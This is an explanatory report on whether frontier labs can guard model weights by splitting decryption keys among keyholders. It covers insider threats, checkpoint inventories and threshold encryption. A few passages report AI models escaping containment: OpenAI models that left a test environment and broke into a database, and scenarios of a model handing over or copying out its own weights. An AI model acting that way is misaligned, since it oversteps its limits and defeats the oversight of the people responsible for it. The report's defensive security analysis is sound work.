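# Can threshold custody of frontier AI model weights work at the scale of a working lab?

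## What is threshold custody of model weights, and what is it meant to prevent?

Threshold custody of model weights is a way of guarding the files that hold an artificial intelligence model. The company that trained the model encrypts the files and splits the decryption key among several keyholders, who may be people or institutions, so that a minimum number of them must cooperate to unlock the model. With five keyholders and a minimum of three, no employee, including the chief executive, can unlock the model alone to copy it or start it up in a new place. The mathematics dates from 1979 and is simple enough to do by hand. It is much less settled whether the method suits a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable models of the day and constantly writes, copies and alters such files.

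### Why a copy is enough

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the model's output fits an enormous body of data, so whatever the model has learned is in the weights. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage.

Model weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also gives an estimate for running a finished model of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Both models are now old, but the gap between the two costs explains why a thief would rather copy weights than train a model. The thief would also need computers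 and the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, but RAND thinks it might be possible to infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

A thief with a copy of the weights also avoids the filters, usage logs and account bans that the lab applies to its own service. The thief is in the same position as someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, defines these as models that anyone can run, fine-tune or inspect. Nobody can recall a copy once it is out. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

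### The insider problem

Much of computer security is designed to keep outsiders out, but an employee with valid credentials already has access. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the labs, who disagreed about a lot but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Some thought that weights cannot be secure unless a lab drastically cuts the number of people with access, perhaps to a few dozen or fewer. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

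Insiders do not have to start out disloyal. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job at the target company. An outsider who takes over an employee's laptop is also, for practical purposes, an insider.

Threshold custody mainly addresses a narrower worry about the few people who run the company or maintain its computer systems. A stronger firewall doesn't stop someone who has the authority to open it. An administrator who maintains the storage can often read what is on it, because repairs require that access. An executive may have no passwords, but can tell the administrator to copy the weights or to run a version without safeguards on a private group of machines, and can fire anyone who objects. The motive might be money, pressure from a government, or a wish for sole use of a very capable system. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments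 have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, a July 2026 article, describes scenarios in which a malicious insider gets an internal model to hand its own weights to a foreign government, or removes its safety filters and has it carry out a large cyberattack.

RAND's scale of five security levels, now common shorthand in the field, shows roughly where insiders rank among other threats. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

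| Level | Attackers that the system should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the handful of most capable states |

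RAND leaves insiders out of SL2 and calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. It first addresses them at SL3, where its recommendations include requiring more than one person to approve sensitive actions. But the insider in RAND's definition of SL3 is a disgruntled employee, and a chief executive who can rewrite the rules is harder to guard against. RAND comes closer to addressing that threat at SL4, where it recommends vetting investors and others in positions of influence and giving the security team the power to refuse compromises. No one could achieve SL5 when RAND wrote its report.

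Outsiders can only guess how secure the labs are. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk on the site of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker put most frontier labs between SL2 and SL3 but stressed that this was a personal estimate. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them broadly at SL3 in 2026. Even a lab at SL3 may not protect against sophisticated insiders, who matter most here. In the policy for its own third tier of safeguards, as quoted in the forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Anthropic promised controls against basic insider risk but put sophisticated insiders out of scope.

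### How to split a secret

The method comes from the cryptographer Adi Shamir's 1979 paper, *How to Share a Secret*. It begins with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, the smallest solution takes 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir used arithmetic instead, splitting a secret number into n pieces, now usually called shares. In this k-of-n scheme, any k shares determine the secret, but any k − 1 leave every possible value exactly as likely as before.

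The two-of-three case needs only a straight line. Two points fix a line, and one point does not, since lines of every slope pass through it. Take the secret to be 7 and let it be the height of the line at x = 0. Choose a slope at random, say 3. The line is

f(x) = 7 + 3x, modulo 11.

"Modulo 11" means counting on a clock with eleven hours, numbered 0 to 10, so that 11 becomes 0 and 13 becomes 2. Three keyholders, Ana, Ben and Chloe, receive the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3:

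- Ana: 7 + 3 = 10
- Ben: 7 + 6 = 13, which is 2 on the clock
- Chloe: 7 + 9 = 16, which is 5 on the clock

Ben and Chloe can combine their points to find the secret, which is the height at x = 0. The height goes from 2 at x = 2 to 5 at x = 3, so the slope is 3. Going back two steps from Ben's point gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 on an eleven-hour clock. Ana and Ben get the same answer. Their heights go from 10 to 2, a change of −8, which is 3 on the clock, and going back one step from Ana's point gives 10 − 3 = 7. For Ana and Chloe, the change is −5, or 6 on the clock, over two steps, so the slope is again 3 and the secret is again 7.

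Ana learns nothing about the secret from her share alone. Her 10 fits a secret of 7 with slope 3, a secret of 0 with slope 10, and a secret of 4 with slope 6. Each of the eleven candidates has exactly one slope that matches her share. Since the slope was random, she has no reason to prefer any of them, so more computing power would not help her. Higher thresholds use curves instead of lines. Three points determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. Sharing a real 256-bit encryption key requires replacing the prime 11 with one of about 78 digits, or cutting the key into smaller blocks.

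The choice of k and n determines who can open the files and who can block access. In a three-of-five scheme, the lab can lose two shares and still open its files, and a thief who steals two gains nothing. Any three keyholders can block everyone else by refusing to take part. In a five-of-five scheme, every keyholder has a veto, which Shamir warned could paralyze a group. Losing one share would also lock the files permanently, unless the lab had kept another way to open them. RAND's SL5 measures rule out keeping one, under what RAND calls an irrecoverable key policy.

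The same mathematics can also concentrate power in one person. Shamir described a company that gives its president three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one, with a threshold of three, so that the president can sign checks alone. Applied to model weights, this arrangement would restore the power that custody should remove. Nor does a threshold ensure that the keyholders are independent. Three executives with one share each can meet it, but they are hardly independent if they all owe their jobs to the same president.

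A split key needs extra protection when it is created and when it is used. The textbook The Joy of Cryptography uses "dealer" for a person who has the secret, generates the shares and hands them out. A dealer who keeps a copy of the secret can use it without the keyholders, so the lab must either watch the key's creation closely or use one of the existing methods that need no dealer. When the key is used, the shares may be combined in one place. Shamir's check-signing machine, for example, accepts three magnetic cards, assembles a temporary copy of the full key, signs, and destroys the copy. The whole secret is in that machine until the copy is destroyed. If the key decrypts a model, the decrypted weights are also in one place, and whoever controls that machine may be able to keep them.

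### Splitting the key and leaving the weights whole

It is far easier to encrypt the weights in the ordinary way and split only the 32-byte key than to apply Shamir's scheme to the weights directly. Splitting the weights would make each share about as large as the weights themselves. A 2-terabyte model with five keyholders would need 10 terabytes of shares, and each unlocking under a three-of-five rule would require gathering 6 terabytes.

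Large systems add another layer, called envelope encryption. Each file gets its own data key, and a master key encrypts the data keys. The system can then safely store each encrypted data key next to its file. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs a widely used service of this kind. Its documentation notes that keys can be encrypted under further keys, but one key at the top must remain unencrypted so that the others can be decrypted. AWS keeps its top-level keys inside tamper-resistant hardware. Under threshold custody, the lab would split the top key. Layering also saves work when a master key changes, because the lab re-encrypts only the data keys, which are a few bytes each, rather than terabytes of weights.

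### Two-party authorization

The control that labs describe publicly is related to threshold custody and easily confused with it. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called for "two-party control" over all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models. Under this design, nobody has standing access to the critical systems. An engineer must ask a coworker for access and give a business reason, and the access lasts for a limited time. Anthropic compared this to a vault that takes two people with two keys to open.

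Two-party authorization is weaker than a vault with two keys, where neither key works alone. The system already has everything it needs to open the files, and a program checks whether a second person has clicked "approve" before it goes ahead. An administrator of that program may be able to change the rule, create a second account to approve the first, or switch the check off during maintenance. A lab can reduce this risk by also requiring a second approval for changes to the approval program, and Anthropic's wording, which covers all the systems involved, seems to require that. The protection still depends on the software being correct and on the people who can replace it. A split key has no such setting to change, because fewer than k shares are not enough to reconstruct the key, whatever rank or privileges their holders have.

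This is an advantage against the senior insider, but only while the files stay locked. Two-party authorization has other advantages, because it can cover hundreds of different actions, it expires automatically, and the second person can be any colleague who is awake. A sensible lab would probably want both, with approvals for everyday work and a split key for the few things that nobody should ever be able to open alone.

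### The limits of custody

Custody governs the copying and unlocking of weights. Once a model is running, the keyholders have no say in what authorized users ask of it. Transformer's article notes that researchers who evaluate models often work with "helpful-only" variants, which lack the safeguards of the public version. A researcher could misuse such a variant through an approved account without stealing weights or needing a key. A chief executive could likewise give orders to a model already in service without involving the keyholders. Starting that model on unapproved machines would involve them again if those machines needed a fresh unlocking.

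Two incidents in 2026 were of kinds that threshold custody is not meant to prevent. In July, OpenAI announced that models without guardrails had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into a Hugging Face database. OpenAI itself had started those models for a test it had approved. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April in which an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. In that account, the group used a model that was already running, and a split key does not stop that.

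### What the labs have said in public

Four web searches on 4 December 2026 found no lab that publicly says it runs threshold custody of its weights. The searches did not name Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI and did not cover news, so the result is weak evidence about those three companies. The controls that Anthropic and OpenAI have described involve approval rather than threshold custody. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its third tier of safeguards lists two-party authorization and caps on outgoing data. OpenAI requires several parties to approve access to unreleased weights, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. In a paper on security for its OpenAI for Countries program, OpenAI says that it alone approves access, which keeps control inside the company.

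A lab might use such a scheme without disclosing it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* states that the company has removed passages from the public version, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections, while staff and board see the full text. The public record therefore cannot show that no lab splits the key to its model weights, but it also contains no example from which to learn how much of a burden the practice is.

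### Four practical obstacles

Threshold custody would be easy for a lab that had one finished model in one file and opened it twice a year. A working lab is different because it has spare copies, and RAND warns that a thief can steal the weights from a less secure copy however well the main one is protected. Custody therefore has to cover every copy that matters, or someone has to decide which copies do not matter.

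During training, a lab saves many copies of the model's current state, called checkpoints, so that it can resume after a failure or go back to an earlier point. Staff also create many variants by fine-tuning a model, compressing it or removing its safeguards for testing, and each variant is a new set of weights that may be as dangerous as the original. To serve customers, the lab runs replicas of the same weights on many machines in several data centers, and each machine needs the weights in usable form. These copies and the machines that hold them change quickly. Training jobs crash and restart at night, new machines have to load the model within minutes when demand rises, and a new version can replace the old one before five keyholders have found a time to meet.

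## How many versions and copies of a model does a lab hold, and can it keep track of them?

A lab saves a large model thousands of times while training it and deletes most of those copies within hours. The rest differ in size, who reads them and how long they stay useful. The table follows a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters from pretraining, in which it learns from a huge body of text, through post-training, which turns it into a usable assistant, to retirement. At two bytes per parameter, its weights fill 2 terabytes (TB). The sizes in the table are illustrative calculations, and the retention times are inferred from what each copy is for, not taken from any lab's schedule.

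| Copy | Size | Who or what reads it | How often | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery checkpoint | 12 TB | The training job | After a crash | Hours to days |
| Milestone checkpoint | 2 TB, or 12 TB if training may resume from it | Researchers and evaluators | At planned tests and for later comparisons | Months to years |
| Post-training checkpoint | 2 to 12 TB | Researchers choosing what to release | Daily while the work lasts | Weeks, or years for the winner |
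| Variant without safeguards | 2 TB | Safety evaluators | For weeks at a time | As long as tests may recur |
| Customer fine-tune | 2 TB as a full copy, a few gigabytes as an adapter | Serving machines | Whenever the customer sends requests | As long as the customer wants it |
| Compressed version | 0.5 to 1 TB | Serving machines | At every start of a replica | Until the release retires |
| Serving replica | 0.5 to 2 TB in accelerator memory | The running service | Constantly | Hours to weeks |
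| Backup | Same as the original | Nobody, barring a disaster | Almost never | Years |

### Saving a model while it trains

A large training run spreads one model over thousands of accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic, and when one of them breaks, the whole job usually stops. Meta's Llama 3 training run, on about 16,000 accelerators, stopped 466 times in 54 days, or roughly every 2.8 hours. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts 419 of those stops as unexpected failures. After each failure, a job has to go back to its last recovery checkpoint and repeat the work done since then.

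If Meta had saved every 30 minutes, for example, each failure would have lost 15 minutes of work on average, and the 419 failures together about 105 hours, or 8% of the run. Saving more often reduces the work lost, but each save slows training. *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which saving took up to 12% of training time, and 43% in extreme cases.

A recovery checkpoint is much larger than the finished model because it contains the full training state. For every parameter, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) keeps a precise copy of the weight and two running statistics about recent adjustments, each four bytes, for a total of 12 bytes. The accelerators do most of their arithmetic with a less precise two-byte copy, which a lab can leave out of the checkpoint because rounding the precise copy recreates it. Han and colleagues include it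 and arrive at 14 bytes. Reported sizes are in the same range. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of 25 gigabytes of weights and 148 gigabytes of optimizer data for a model with 13 billion parameters. *BITSNAP* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a calculated size of 2.3 TB for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

An old recovery checkpoint still matters for security, even if engineers regard it as scrap. A thief can discard the running statistics, round the high-precision weights that remain and run the model.

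At 12 bytes per parameter, the trillion-parameter model has a training state of 12 TB. Saving it every 30 minutes for 90 days produces 4,320 checkpoints, which would take up about 52 petabytes (52,000 TB) if the lab kept them all. At 14 bytes per parameter, the total would be about 60 petabytes.

Each checkpoint also consists of many files. Writing 12 TB to one fast drive, at the 3.5 gigabytes per second that Peng and colleagues assume, would take 57 minutes, which is longer than the interval between saves, so the accelerators write their own parts of the training state in parallel. Maurya and colleagues counted 204 files in one checkpoint of the 13-billion-parameter model, split over only 16 accelerators. If 10,000 accelerators each wrote one file per save, 4,320 checkpoints would contain 43 million files.

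### Why most checkpoints disappear

A frontier lab could probably afford to keep every checkpoint. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing 52 petabytes would cost about $1 million a month. But this would have little benefit, because once a newer checkpoint is safely stored, there is almost no reason to return to the one from half an hour earlier.

Older checkpoints are still useful when a problem shows up late. Maurya and colleagues mention PaLM and GLM-130B, two large language models whose error suddenly jumped during training. Such jumps are hard to predict, and the most practical remedy is to go back to an earlier checkpoint, change something and continue. A sensible lab therefore keeps some of its older checkpoints. It might keep the last three saves, one a day for the past week and one a week for the whole run. After 90 days that leaves about 22 checkpoints and 264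 TB, half a percent of the storage needed to keep every checkpoint.

Labs keep milestone checkpoints longer because people want to study them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organization that evaluates frontier models, describes a hypothetical developer that tests its model at every doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), after each phase of post-training, and before more teams get access. Ten doublings take a run from a thousandth of its final compute to the end, so testing on this schedule requires perhaps a few dozen checkpoints, not thousands.

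Some research needs far more saved copies of a model. Maurya and colleagues list research into why a training run went wrong, how a model changes as it learns, and how to merge several states of a model into one. They write that for some of these purposes, a team may save the model as often as every iteration, which is a single round of adjustments to the weights.

### Saving only what has changed

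Engineers have found ways to save more often without writing 12 TB each time. One is the differential checkpoint, which stores only the changes since an earlier full checkpoint. Peng and colleagues compared two successive iterations of GPT-2 Medium, a small, old model, and found that only 15% of its two-byte weights had changed. Their format uses one bit per parameter to mark whether it has changed and two bytes to store each new value. If 15% of a trillion parameters have changed, the marks take 0.125 TB and the new values take 0.3 TB, for a total of 0.425 TB instead of 2 TB.

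This is a nearly fivefold saving. The 16-fold saving that Peng and colleagues advertise is the most their format can reach, because one bit is a sixteenth of two bytes, and it requires weights that have hardly changed. Their system shrinks the optimizer's numbers, which make up most of the checkpoint, only by half and with a small loss of precision.

Tiered checkpointing spreads the copies over several kinds of storage. Han and colleagues built a system that frequently saves small differential checkpoints in the memory of the machine that made them and of a neighboring machine, and less often saves full base checkpoints to remote storage. After a software crash, the job restarts from the machine's own memory. If the machine breaks, the neighbor still has a copy, and if a whole rack loses power, the remote copy survives. In tests with models of up to 40 billion parameters on 16 accelerators,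 a save took less than 10 seconds. A frontier run is hundreds of times larger, so it could use the same storage layout but may not match that speed.

A lab that saves only to remote storage keeps its checkpoints in one storage system. A tiered layout also puts them in the main memory of every machine in the cluster. Those machines already hold part of the running model on their accelerators, so no new machines become sensitive, but each now also holds its neighbor's part and recent history. The system deletes the copies in memory only after the matching base checkpoint has reached remote storage for the whole cluster, so they stay in memory longer when storage is slow.

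A differential checkpoint is of little use to a thief without its base checkpoint. The base alone is almost as useful as the latest state, because it is usually no more than tens to hundreds of iterations behind.

Sun and colleagues go further and save each layer of the model separately, only when it has changed enough to be worth writing. After a crash, their system rebuilds the model from the newest saved version of each layer. In post-training, it wrote up to 22.6 times less checkpoint data than existing systems. The restarted model's error stayed within 0.54% of the error in an uninterrupted run.

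This is good engineering, but it makes an inventory harder to keep. The reassembled model combines layers saved at different times, so it never existed as a whole during training. Tuesday noon's checkpoint is now a list of pieces rather than a file or fixed set of files, and Wednesday's checkpoint may need some of the same pieces. If the lab loses track of which lists use which pieces, it may delete a piece it still needs, or delete a list but leave all the pieces of a complete model in storage.

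### Variants, adapters and running copies

Post-training turns one pretrained model into many versions. Teams try different data and settings in parallel, and each attempt produces its own checkpoints. In an invented but modest example, 50 attempts with 20 checkpoints each would produce 1,000 sets of weights, totaling 2 petabytes. The lab may release only one of them, although many of the others are nearly as capable. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and learns from its scores, adds short-lived copies because the machines that generate the practice answers repeatedly need updated weights.

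Post-training also produces helpful-only variants for evaluators. Evaluators use them because testing a model that refuses to discuss weapons reveals little about whether it could help someone build one. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign it commit to giving evaluators the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version if one exists, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. The commitment generally covers outside evaluators as well as the company's own.

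A lab needs such a variant more than once. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, and signatories must generally update their report on their most capable models every six months. The lab therefore has to keep the variant, or be able to make it again, for as long as the model is in service.

Customers add more variants when they pay a lab to fine-tune a model on their data. A full fine-tune changes all the weights and produces another 2 TB. An adapter stores a small correction and leaves the original weights unchanged. For a square table of weights with 16,384 rows and columns, a full table of changes has 268 million numbers. The usual method replaces it with two thin tables, one with 16 columns and the other with 16 rows, which together have 524,288 numbers, or 0.2% as many. If the whole model shrank in proportion, an adapter would take 4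 GB, and 10,000 customers would need 40 TB instead of 20 PB. An adapter does nothing without the model it corrects, so a lab that uses adapters has far fewer complete models to guard.

A compressed version, by contrast, works on its own. Labs can make a model cheaper to serve by storing each weight with fewer bits, usually with some loss of quality. The trillion-parameter model shrinks to 1 TB at eight bits per weight and 0.5 TB at four, so it takes less time to steal.

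Most of the complete copies that exist at any moment are replicas. If the lab serves the model on 10,000 accelerators in groups of 16, it runs 625 replicas, and the machines may also cache the files on local disks to start faster. These copies are identical, so an inventory needs only one entry for the version and a list of the machines that run it. Backups are easy to forget because software makes them on a schedule, often in another building, and deleting the original does not delete them.

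### Registries and fingerprints

An inventory of models requires a definition of what counts as one model. European law uses a very broad one. A European Commission guideline, quoted by METR, treats everything the provider develops from one large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The glossary in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) allows for many versions of a model, including ones with different safeguards or fine-tuning. This broad definition suits a regulator who wants to prevent a lab from escaping its duties by renaming a fine-tune, but a lab needs much smaller units to decide who may unlock which file.

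The basic tool is a registry, a database with an entry for every stored copy. A useful entry would give the copy's version and location, which key decrypts it, who may read it and when it should be deleted. A training run produces too many checkpoints for people to register by hand, so the software that writes each checkpoint has to register it too. A modern database can easily handle tens of millions of entries. The registry's weakness is that it misses copies made outside the approved software, for instance when a researcher copies a model to another cluster for an urgent experiment and forgets about it.

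Scanning storage can catch some of these. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, typically 32 bytes. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single bit produces a completely different one. The lab can hash every large file it finds and compare the results with the registry. Hashing a 2 TB model from one fast drive takes about ten minutes, so the work is tedious but feasible.

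Hashes can identify only exact copies. Compression rounds a weight of 0.7312 to perhaps 0.75, along with a trillion others, so the compressed file has a new hash even though it behaves almost like the original. Fine-tuning also changes the hash completely, even when the weights change so little that a user might not notice a difference. In a test by Sun and colleagues on a seven-billion-parameter model, most layers needed around 200 iterations of fine-tuning to accumulate changes of about a tenth of a percent.

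Copies of the same weights can have different hashes. Splitting the weights into 16 files instead of eight changes the hashes, and so does encrypting a file with a new data key. A thief can also hide a copy from a hash search by altering one byte. Encryption makes the inventory harder still, because a scanner without the keys cannot tell a forgotten model from any other large encrypted file.

A lab could search for near-copies of a model by comparing weights, since light fine-tuning changes them only slightly. But the program that does this would have to read decrypted weights everywhere the lab stores them, which would make it a very attractive target for attackers.

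### Signatures and family trees

To sign a model, the lab lists the hashes of all its files and signs the list with a secret key. Any machine with the matching public key can then check that the files are the ones the lab approved. This protects against tampering, such as replacing a model with a version that has a hidden flaw. It doesn't prevent theft, because a stolen model runs equally well with or without its signature.

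A lineage record lets a lab trace a compressed or fine-tuned model back to the original, even though their hashes differ. Whenever a job turns one model into another, it records the hashes of the parent and the child, the program it ran and the person who started it. If the lab finds that a pretraining checkpoint has a dangerous ability, it can use these records to find and restrict every model derived from that checkpoint.

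The tree is complete only if every job that creates a version or copy records it there. Signing each record makes false entries hard to forge but doesn't reveal missing ones. Refusing to start unregistered models on the company's own machines would close part of this gap by making unrecorded copies hard to use inside the lab, though they would still be useful to someone who took them elsewhere.

A lab can probably keep a good inventory of the copies its own systems make, even if there are millions of files, but it cannot prove that the inventory is complete. Under threshold custody, the lab should therefore encrypt the weights before first writing them to storage. If it encrypts them later, it first has to find the unencrypted copies.

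### Rules about where weights may be

In 2024, RAND advised labs to centralize all copies of their weights on a limited number of access-controlled and monitored systems. It found that labs had not widely adopted this or its other priority measures, though it thought all of them feasible within a year. That finding may not hold now. Tiered checkpoints and hundreds of replicas can be consistent with the advice, because thousands of machines behind one set of access rules can be easier to monitor than a few forgotten storage accounts.

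The European Code makes a similar idea a commitment. Signatories agree to keep a secure internal registry of every device and location where they store unreleased model parameters. They also agree to set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, to encrypt parameters in storage and in transit as appropriate, and to decrypt them only for legitimate use and only into memory that loses its contents at shutdown. These duties last until the lab publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them, so they still cover an old checkpoint on a backup disk. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download.

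The registry's stated purpose is to account for all copies, but the measure covers devices and locations. The Code's list of security measures does not mention hashes, signatures or lineage. A lab might know every building and storage system that holds its weights without knowing how many helpful-only variants those systems contain.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and a signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. But the underlying obligations in the EU's AI Act are binding, and include protecting the most advanced models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The European Commission says the security chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers, and the experts who led the drafting assumed between five and 15. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models a company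 never releases.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about safety and security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission was still reviewing the replies in October, and the requests do not mean that anyone has broken the rules, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) pointed out. The same article names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

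The Code's definition of insider threats, its most interesting part for threshold custody, includes senior management and a model that copies itself out. The listed measures against these threats include background checks, training, isolated environments for models and a limit on how many people have direct access to the weights. None of these measures requires a second person's approval or a split key. Under the Code, encryption keys belong on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip inside a computer, so a signatory can meet the standard with machines that unlock the weights without anyone's approval.

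## Can a few keyholders protect thousands of files?

Three keyholders can protect any number of files if they guard one key that unlocks all the other keys. This takes little computing power. The keyholders' attention is much scarcer, and a lab needs less of it when each approval opens more files.

### From the root key down to a file

A lab with thousands of checkpoints would probably add a third layer to the envelope encryption described earlier. The keyholders share the root key at the top. The middle layer has one key for each training run, or for each class of artifact, such as variants without safeguards. At the bottom, every file has its own data key.

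In one workable design, the run key is a pair, with a public half that can only encrypt and a private half that can decrypt. The lab uses it as follows:

1. Before training starts, the lab generates the pair, encrypts the private half under the root key and erases the original.
2. When the training job saves a file, the machine that writes it picks a random data key and encrypts the file. It then encrypts the data key with the run's public half, stores the result next to the file and erases the data key itself.
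3. When someone needs to read the file, the keyholders unlock the run's private half. A machine uses it to recover the data key, and uses the data key to decrypt the file.

Saving a checkpoint requires only the public half of the run key, so the job can save checkpoints overnight without a keyholder's help. The process is most vulnerable at the first step, because the machine that creates the run key could keep a copy.

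Dey, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) object in *HiSE* to public-key encryption because anyone can encrypt, so an attacker could plant false data. A lab could deal with this by signing its checkpoints. Dey and colleagues prefer threshold symmetric encryption, in which a program has to contact several key servers to encrypt as well as to decrypt. The servers can then refuse or record a write, but a training job can't save a checkpoint when too few servers are running.

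### Encrypting 12 terabytes

Suppose a training cluster has 1,000 hosts, the computers that contain the accelerators, and each can encrypt 2 gigabytes per second. If the hosts split a 12-terabyte recovery checkpoint evenly, each encrypts 12 gigabytes, which takes 6 seconds. A single host would need 100 minutes to encrypt the whole checkpoint.

Stopping training for 6 seconds at each 30-minute save would take up 0.3% of the time. Training doesn't have to stop, though, because the hosts' ordinary processors can encrypt while the accelerators keep running. Encrypting all 4,320 checkpoints of the 90-day run in the previous section would take 7.2 hours. These figures are illustrative, but even if encryption took five times as long, stopping for it would take up less than 2% of the time.

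Storage is no obstacle either. Encryption barely changes the size of a file, and 43 million data keys of 32 bytes each fit in 1.4 gigabytes. Encrypted data looks random and doesn't compress, so the lab has to compress files, or compare them with earlier checkpoints, before encrypting them.

### Using a key that nobody assembles

Shamir's check-signing machine briefly puts the whole key together each time it signs. Threshold decryption avoids this by having each keyholder's machine do part of the calculation with its own share and send only the result. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes the general idea as a distributed computation that gives the output of an ordinary cryptographic algorithm without combining the secret key in any one place. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets widely used encryption standards.

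The earlier example of Ana, Ben and Chloe shows how this works. Their secret was 7, their shares were 10, 2 and 5, and any two of them could recover the secret. The calculation now uses a 23-hour clock. On that clock the powers of 2 repeat after 11 steps, so shares made on an 11-hour clock work as exponents.

- **The public key** is 2 to the power of the secret: 2⁷ = 128, which is 13 on the clock.
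- **To lock a data key**, say 5, a machine picks a random number, say 4. It stores 2⁴ = 16. It also raises the public key to the same power, 13⁴, which is 18, and uses that as a mask: 5 × 18 = 90, which is 21. It stores 16 and 21 and erases the rest.
- **Ben and Chloe** each raise the stored 16 to the power of their own share. Ben gets 16² = 3 and Chloe gets 16⁵ = 6. They send these two results to the machine that wants the data key.
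- **That machine** cubes Ben's result and divides it by the square of Chloe's. On the clock, 27 ÷ 36 is 4 ÷ 13, which is 18, because 18 × 13 = 234 = 4. This is the mask, and 21 ÷ 18 gives back the data key, 5.

The cube and the square come from the straight line in Shamir's scheme. The line's height at zero is three times Ben's share minus twice Chloe's, which is 6 − 10 = −4, or 7 on the eleven-hour clock. Because the shares are now exponents, tripling becomes cubing, doubling becomes squaring, and subtracting becomes dividing. The requesting machine gets the result of using 7 as the exponent without ever holding the 7, and neither share leaves its owner's machine.

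With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret by trying all the exponents. Real systems use numbers of about 77 digits or more, and nobody knows a practical way to find the secret from those on an ordinary computer. Keyholders can also attach a proof to each partial result, so that anyone who sends a wrong number gets caught.

The method protects only the root key. The data key, 5 in the example, ends up whole on the requesting machine, and so do the weights it decrypts.

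### The alternative: one key in a hardware module

A lab could instead keep the root key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. Each keyholder carries a card, and the module works only after enough of them have inserted their cards. In some designs, the cards hold shares of the key, which the module combines to reassemble it. In others, the module already holds the complete key, and the cards authorize its use.

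Either way, the complete key is in one device, and everyone has to trust the device's maker and whoever can physically reach it. Dey and colleagues add that HSMs need dedicated facilities, are complicated to update and can leak secrets through side channels, such as the power a chip draws while it calculates. Threshold decryption doesn't keep the complete key in one device, and it runs on ordinary servers. But those servers have to be under separate control, because if a lab runs all five in one cloud account, that account's administrators can collect the shares and rebuild the root key.

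A lab can split a key among several keyholders and still protect it in hardware by keeping each share inside its keyholder's own HSM. *Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* (2026) proposes this for five financial regulators, any three of whom can decrypt a record of a blockchain transaction. This looks like the strongest of these options for model weights, but the lab would have to buy and maintain five HSMs instead of one.

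### How fast threshold decryption is

In a test of that proposal's three-of-five scheme, decryption took less than 200 milliseconds on average over 30 trials, most of it spent exchanging messages. Creating and distributing the shares, which is done only once, took about half a second.

*Thetacrypt* (Barbaraci, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) measured how many requests such a system can handle on modest machines, each with one virtual processor for the task. With seven machines, three of which had to take part, the faster of the two decryption schemes tested handled 64 requests per second before delays rose steeply. With 31 machines the figure was 16 in the paper's discussion and 8 in its summary table, and with 127 machines it was 2. Spreading the machines over several regions of the world made each answer slower but left the capacity about the same. That helps custody, because keyholders should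 be in different places.

The size of the request made little difference, because only a short key goes through the threshold step and ordinary encryption does the rest. The keyholders' machines therefore spend no more time on a 2 TB model than on an email.

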